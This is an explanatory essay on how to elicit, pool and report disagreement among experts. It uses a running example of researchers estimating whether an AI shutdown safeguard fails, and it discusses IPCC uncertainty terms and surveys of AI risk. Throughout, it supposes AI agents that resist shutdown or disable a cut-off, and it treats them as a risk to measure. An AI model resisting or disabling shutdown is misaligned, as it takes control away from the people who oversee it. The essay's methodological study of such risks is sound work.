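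Until there is evidence that good calibration on the test questions carries over to questions about shutdown, weighting researchers by calibration could settle a dispute about shutdown on grounds that have little to do with it. The five researchers who put the chance of a safeguard failing at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% average 31%. Splitting all the weight equally between the first two gives a pooled estimate of 3%, while splitting it between the last two gives 70%. The laboratory in that example should buy its backup if the chance of failure is above 15%. Of the ten possible pairs of researchers, three give an estimate below 15% and seven give one above it.

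### Reputation as a substitute

Citation counts are easy to collect and can be used without waiting for any question to resolve, but they measure influence, and the most cited people in a dispute are often those who started it. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, tried weights based on experts' professional networks. These weights beat equal weights in most of the studies examined, but the calibration of the pooled answers was sometimes unacceptably poor. In alignment research, citation counts also depend on which literature is included, and someone famous for work on image recognition may have read nothing about AI shutdown.

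Self-rated expertise has a similar problem. In Field's survey, the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, so giving more weight to people who say they are familiar with the arguments would move the result towards concern, whether or not the arguments are sound.

Colleagues are not much better judges. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. Peer ratings could still help organisers find people to invite, since they may be a fair guide to who knows the literature.

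### Scoring predictions of other people's answers

Another family of methods asks people to predict what others will say, and so gets something to score without waiting for the truth.

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Suppose everyone on a panel predicts that 25% will agree that current training methods tend to produce agents that resist shutdown, and 40% do agree. The first part of each person's score is:

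ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

People who agreed get ln(40/25), or 0.47, and people who disagreed get ln(60/75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view should therefore expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, so they can expect to score best by answering honestly. Prelec's proof assumes a large panel whose members started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Researchers from rival schools of thought probably don't fit that description.

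The method has had some success at drawing out awkward answers. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. Of those whose scores determined a donation to charity, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The method would be useful in a field where some people hesitate to give an unpopular number. But a researcher can honestly report a mistaken belief, so the score is a poor basis for weighting researchers' answers.

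The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same two answers to judge what is true. It picks whichever response is more common than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes". "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it even if most people voted "yes". Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting on questions with known answers.

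Forecasts have been harder for the rule. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowd predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when applied to people who had shown real knowledge of the subject.

The rule suits the shutdown dispute much less well than it suits questions about state capitals. It works when a minority knows something that the majority has missed and can see why the majority goes wrong. In a long public argument, each side believes it has this advantage over the other. The result also depends on whom the organisers invite. If they deliberately recruit half the panel from each camp, and panellists think that only a quarter of the field expects resistance, "yes" will get 50% of the votes against a predicted 25%. The rule will select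 "yes" as the correct answer because of how the panel was recruited.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If the two groups can't communicate, each member's best strategy may be to work out the most reasonable answer and expect the other group to do the same. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that resolved. Forecasters scored this way did about as well as those scored against the actual outcomes.

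Reciprocal scoring penalises private insight. A researcher with a credence of 0.7 in reliable shutdown who expects the other group's median to be 0.3 should answer 0.3 to score well, even if the 0.7 rests on an experiment nobody else has seen. And if both groups learned the subject from the same few papers, they can predict each other perfectly and both be wrong. The method is a sensible way to pay people for effort on the question about AGI, provided the organisers also ask for each person's own credence and do not turn the scores into weights.

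## Reporting the spread of views

If five researchers put the chance of a shutdown safeguard failing at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%, their mean is about 31%, the same as if all five had answered 31%. A laboratory that is given only the mean can't tell whether the researchers agree.

An average can also describe a position that few people hold. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees whether the field should put more or fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean was −0.14, close to no change, but attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A funder who kept spending the same based on the mean would be going against both groups.

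### What to publish beside the average

The simplest remedy is to publish every answer without names. Thirty answers plotted as dots on a line from 0% to 100% take up little space and show at a glance whether they form one cluster or two. For a quantity such as a failure rate, the organisers can draw each expert's 90% range as a bar, with the pooled range underneath.

The dots don't show why people disagree, so the reasons and cruxes should be there too. For the five researchers, the organisers might publish something like this:

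| Researcher | Chance of failure | Main reason | Finding that would matter most | Chance after that finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | The cut-off is in hardware the model can't reach | A model disables such a cut-off in a test | 40% |
| B | 5% | Today's models nearly always obey verified requests | More capable models obey less often | 25% |
| C | 10% | Staff may install the safeguard wrongly | An audit finds no installation errors | 2% |
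| D | 50% | Training could produce either kind of agent | Small models trained the same way never resist | 20% |
| E | 90% | Capable agents resist shutdown by default | Small models trained the same way never resist | 85% |

C is worried about the staff, not the AI, and an audit could address that worry cheaply. The experiment on small models would reassure D a lot but E hardly at all.

The report should give the pooled figure under several pooling rules and note which rule the organisers chose in advance. When the figures are close together, readers needn't worry about the choice of rule. Here they range from 10% to 31%, so readers should see them all.

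Results by school of thought are also useful, but the organisers should assign people to schools by a separate question, such as what kind of agent each person expects training to produce. If the organisers sort people by their answers to the target question, the schools will always disagree.

Because colleagues may recognise each other's reasons, organisers can publish the dots and the reasons separately, and link them only for panellists who agree.

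Panellists should also be able to object to the summary in public. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for workshop participants, describes how climate scientists do this. Report authors must answer every outside comment on their formal drafts, either by accepting it or by explaining why they did not. The IPCC publishes all the comments and answers once governments accept the report.

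### Splitting the variance

A single calculation can show how much of a panel's total uncertainty comes from disagreement. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a person with credence p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a credence of 50%. If m is the panel's mean, then:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the panel's answers

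The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is individual uncertainty, and the second is disagreement.

For the five researchers, the total is 0.312 × 0.688, or 0.215. Their own variances are 0.0099, 0.0475, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.097. The remaining 0.117 is the variance of their answers, so about 55% of the total lies between people and 45% within them. Other panels can have the same mean and a very different split:

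| Panel | Mean | Total variance | Within people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 31.2% | 31.2% | 0.215 | 100% | 0% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% | 31.2% | 0.215 | 45% | 55% |
| Everyone at 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0% |
| Half at 5%, half at 95% | 50% | 0.250 | 19% | 81% |

The organisers can split the disagreement further by school. In the example, 47% of the total variance is between the three researchers who trust the safeguard and the two who don't, and only 8% is between members of the same school.

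The share that lies between people depends less on who is recruited than the mean does. Adding two more people at 5% moves the mean to 24% and the share to 54%. Adding two at 70% instead moves the mean to 42% and the share to 47%.

Readers can easily confuse the spread between forecasters' central estimates with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Forecasters can agree closely on a central date even if each of them is unsure by a century. The Summit attendees' dates for an even chance of AGI ranged from 2027 to 2045. One reader thought this understated the real variation, because Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. Another reader replied that Kokotajlo's range is one person's uncertainty, while the attendees' range is a collection of many people's medians.

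### What economists disagree about

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a split like this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to find out why economists' forecasts differ. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, asked economists for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for US economic growth, once without conditions and once assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. The economists also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

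The team fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and worked out what they implied for a combined slow-or-moderate scenario. It then pooled the distributions and divided the variance into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| What growth will be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

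Disagreement among economists made up only about 16% of the variance, and the rest was uncertainty that individual economists expressed. Disagreement made up more of the variance in longer-range forecasts. For labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050, it accounted for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 62% in AI professionals' forecasts.

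Nearly all of the disagreement about growth was about AI's effects on the economy rather than the speed of AI progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The forecasts make the new result plausible. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by only 0.13 points.

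The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress may appear to disagree about AI's effects. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that this explains only about a tenth of the measured disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have imagined different mixes of software and robotics within a scenario, and that their sample may lack people who expect the fastest progress.

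A shutdown study could use the same design. Each researcher would estimate the probability that training produces an agent with a stake in staying on, and then the probability of a shutdown failure with and without such an agent. The organisers could then calculate whether the panel disagrees mainly about what training produces or about what the resulting agent would do.

### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

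The IPCC reports uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. Its likelihood scale is for findings that scientists can put a probability on:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Both scales come from a 2010 guidance note.

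The likelihood scale works poorly when a panel is split. The five researchers' mean estimate of the chance that the safeguard will hold is 69%, which is "likely", and their median estimate is 90%, which is "very likely". A reader given only one of these terms wouldn't know that two of the five put the chance at 50% or lower.

A confidence rating combines the strength of the evidence with the level of agreement among studies, which a decision-maker may want to keep apart. Medium confidence can mean that good studies conflict or that a few weak ones agree.

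Many readers interpret probability words differently than the authors intend. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Readers' answers were usually closer to 50% than the official ranges, so they took "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. A later study found the same pattern across 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the word helped, and this would be easy to do in a shutdown study.

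Critics have also argued that seeking consensus removes the most worrying possibilities. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow. The report stated this exclusion, but a range is much easier to quote than the note beside it. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that policymakers also need to hear about extremes that a consensus may leave out or play down. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, points out that levees built for the middle of the projected range are very different from those built for the top. The 2010 guidance partly addressed this criticism by encouraging authors to describe the tails of a distribution when they matter for a decision.

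Fixed terms can also exclude knowledge that doesn't fit them. The chapter argues that findings without a rating are less likely to count as "key findings", which puts interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge at a disadvantage. In a shutdown study, the equivalent would be a theoretical argument that several panellists find persuasive but can't express as a probability. The organisers should still include such an argument in the published report.

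The summaries are also partly negotiated, since delegates from 195 governments approve them line by line and try to reach consensus. During the approval of the 2021 report on climate science, the Saudi delegation repeatedly questioned statements that had no rating or number. *Uncertainty* interprets this as a way of slowing the meeting and raising doubts. German delegates argued instead that some statements were facts and needed no rating. A developer or campaign group with a say over the wording of a shutdown study could use the same tactics, so the organisers should control the final text.

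### How the *International AI Safety Report* presents disagreement

Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but its writers had full discretion over the content.

The section on loss of control states that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The section explains that the sceptics think either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

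The section gives no probabilities, though, so "implausible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The executive summary also omits the dispute about losing control of AI, and its paragraph on the subject describes only what current systems can do. The summary does mention that economists disagree about jobs, so lack of space probably doesn't fully explain the omission.

The discussion of AI progress is more precise. It quotes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Forecasts rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This format is good because it shows each group's answer and a finding that would change it, but the medians don't show the spread within each group.

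The report gives four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as plausible, but none has a probability. A government can use them to check whether a policy would work in every case, but a government that can prepare for only two would also need to know how likely each one is.

The writers acknowledge in the conclusion that contributors differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may be and whether safeguards will be adequate. More than 100 experts took part, so an anonymous poll of them on those three questions would be easy to add to the next edition.

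### From survey to headline

Survey results lose more detail as other people repeat them. In a widely watched 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI.

The figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. AI Impacts invited about 4,270 researchers, of whom 738 replied and 162 answered this question, with a median of 10%. "Half of AI researchers" was therefore about 80 people. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Another question in the same survey, about future AI advances in general, had a median of 5%. Because 10% was the median, it would have been just as accurate to report that half of those who answered put the chance at 10% or less.

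A more recent figure gives the opposite impression. In the abstract of their survey paper, O'Donovan and colleagues write that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". The figure covers only one narrow category of answers about respondents' single biggest worry. It also averages across groups that answered differently. Worries about existential risk or alignment came up in 5% of answers from people who think AGI is inevitable, and in 1% from people who don't. The paper warns against reading too much into the results, but its abstract omits that warning.

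Both claims have some basis, but someone who heard only one would have a badly distorted picture of the field. Organisers can't stop people from shortening their results, but they can supply a headline-length version that keeps the disagreement and doesn't use an average. For the safeguard, it might read, "Three of five researchers put the chance of failure at 10% or less, and two put it at 50% or more."

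### Deciding with a split panel

For a single yes-or-no decision that can't wait, the mean is usually the right estimate to use. The laboratory in the earlier example can spend $15 million on a backup that would prevent a $100 million loss. If it has no reason to trust one researcher more than another, its expected loss without the backup is $31.2 million, so it should buy the backup. The choice would be the same if all five researchers had said 31.2%.

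A vote would lead to the wrong decision. Three of the five researchers put the chance of failure below 15% and would vote against the backup, but the vote would not account for how much the laboratory stands to lose if either of the other two is right.

The spread matters more when the same uncertainty affects many things at once. Suppose the laboratory installs the safeguard at ten sites and would be ruined only if all ten failed. If it treats the mean, 31.2%, as an independent chance of failure at each site, the probability of ruin is 0.312^10, or about 1 in 114,000. But the sites all use the same AI, and the researchers disagree about how it will behave. If the researcher at 90% is right, the chance that all ten fail is 35%. Calculating the chance of ruin for each researcher and then averaging gives 7%, about 8,000 times the first figure.

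Karger and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers need to prepare for extremes, including a steep fall in the share of people in work, as well as for the median. Economists' forecasts for 2030 were about a third more spread out under rapid AI progress than overall.

Disagreement should lead to a test when the test could change the decision and there is time to run it. If the laboratory could learn which of the five researchers was right, it would skip the backup in three cases, with expected losses of $1 million, $5 million and $10 million, and buy it for $15 million in the other two. Its average cost would be $9.2 million instead of $15 million, so knowing who was right is worth up to $5.8 million. If all five researchers had answered 31.2%, there would be no disagreement to resolve, and the laboratory should buy the backup.

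Real tests are less reliable, and a test's value falls quickly as its reliability drops. A test that points to the correct school of thought 90% of the time would be worth about $3 million to the laboratory. One that does so 80% of the time would be worth only about $240,000, because even a reassuring result would leave a 14.6% chance of failure, barely below the 15% at which the backup is worth its cost. Before paying for an experiment, the laboratory should therefore ask each school how likely each result would be if that school were right. If their answers are similar, the experiment will do little to show which school is right.

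### When later answers follow the published ones

A published average can influence the next survey. Panellists who remember that the last result was 31% may treat it as evidence, a safe answer or a starting point. Karger and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their study, where the survey page prominently displayed historical data and most forecasts stayed within the historical range.

Suppose that, a year later, each of the five researchers has moved 30% of the way towards the published mean without learning anything new. The mean is still 31.2%, but the share of the variance that lies between people has fallen from 55% to 27%, so it looks as if half the disagreement has been resolved. If the organisers had published only the median of 10%, and everyone had moved 30% of the way towards that, the mean would have dropped to 25%. A reader would probably conclude that researchers had become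 less worried.

Withholding the results would defeat the purpose of the study, but organisers can limit or measure their influence on later answers. They can collect the second year's answers before releasing the first year's, if the decision can wait that long. They can also ask panellists whether they remember the earlier figure, and recruit some new people each time. With a larger panel, they could remind half the panellists, chosen at random, of the earlier result before asking the question again, then compare the two halves. With only 15 people in each half, this would detect only a large effect.

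Publishing all the answers may also help. A single figure of 31% gives everyone the same number to move towards. If the report instead plots five answers between 1% and 90%, a researcher with an unusual view can see that the panel had no common answer.
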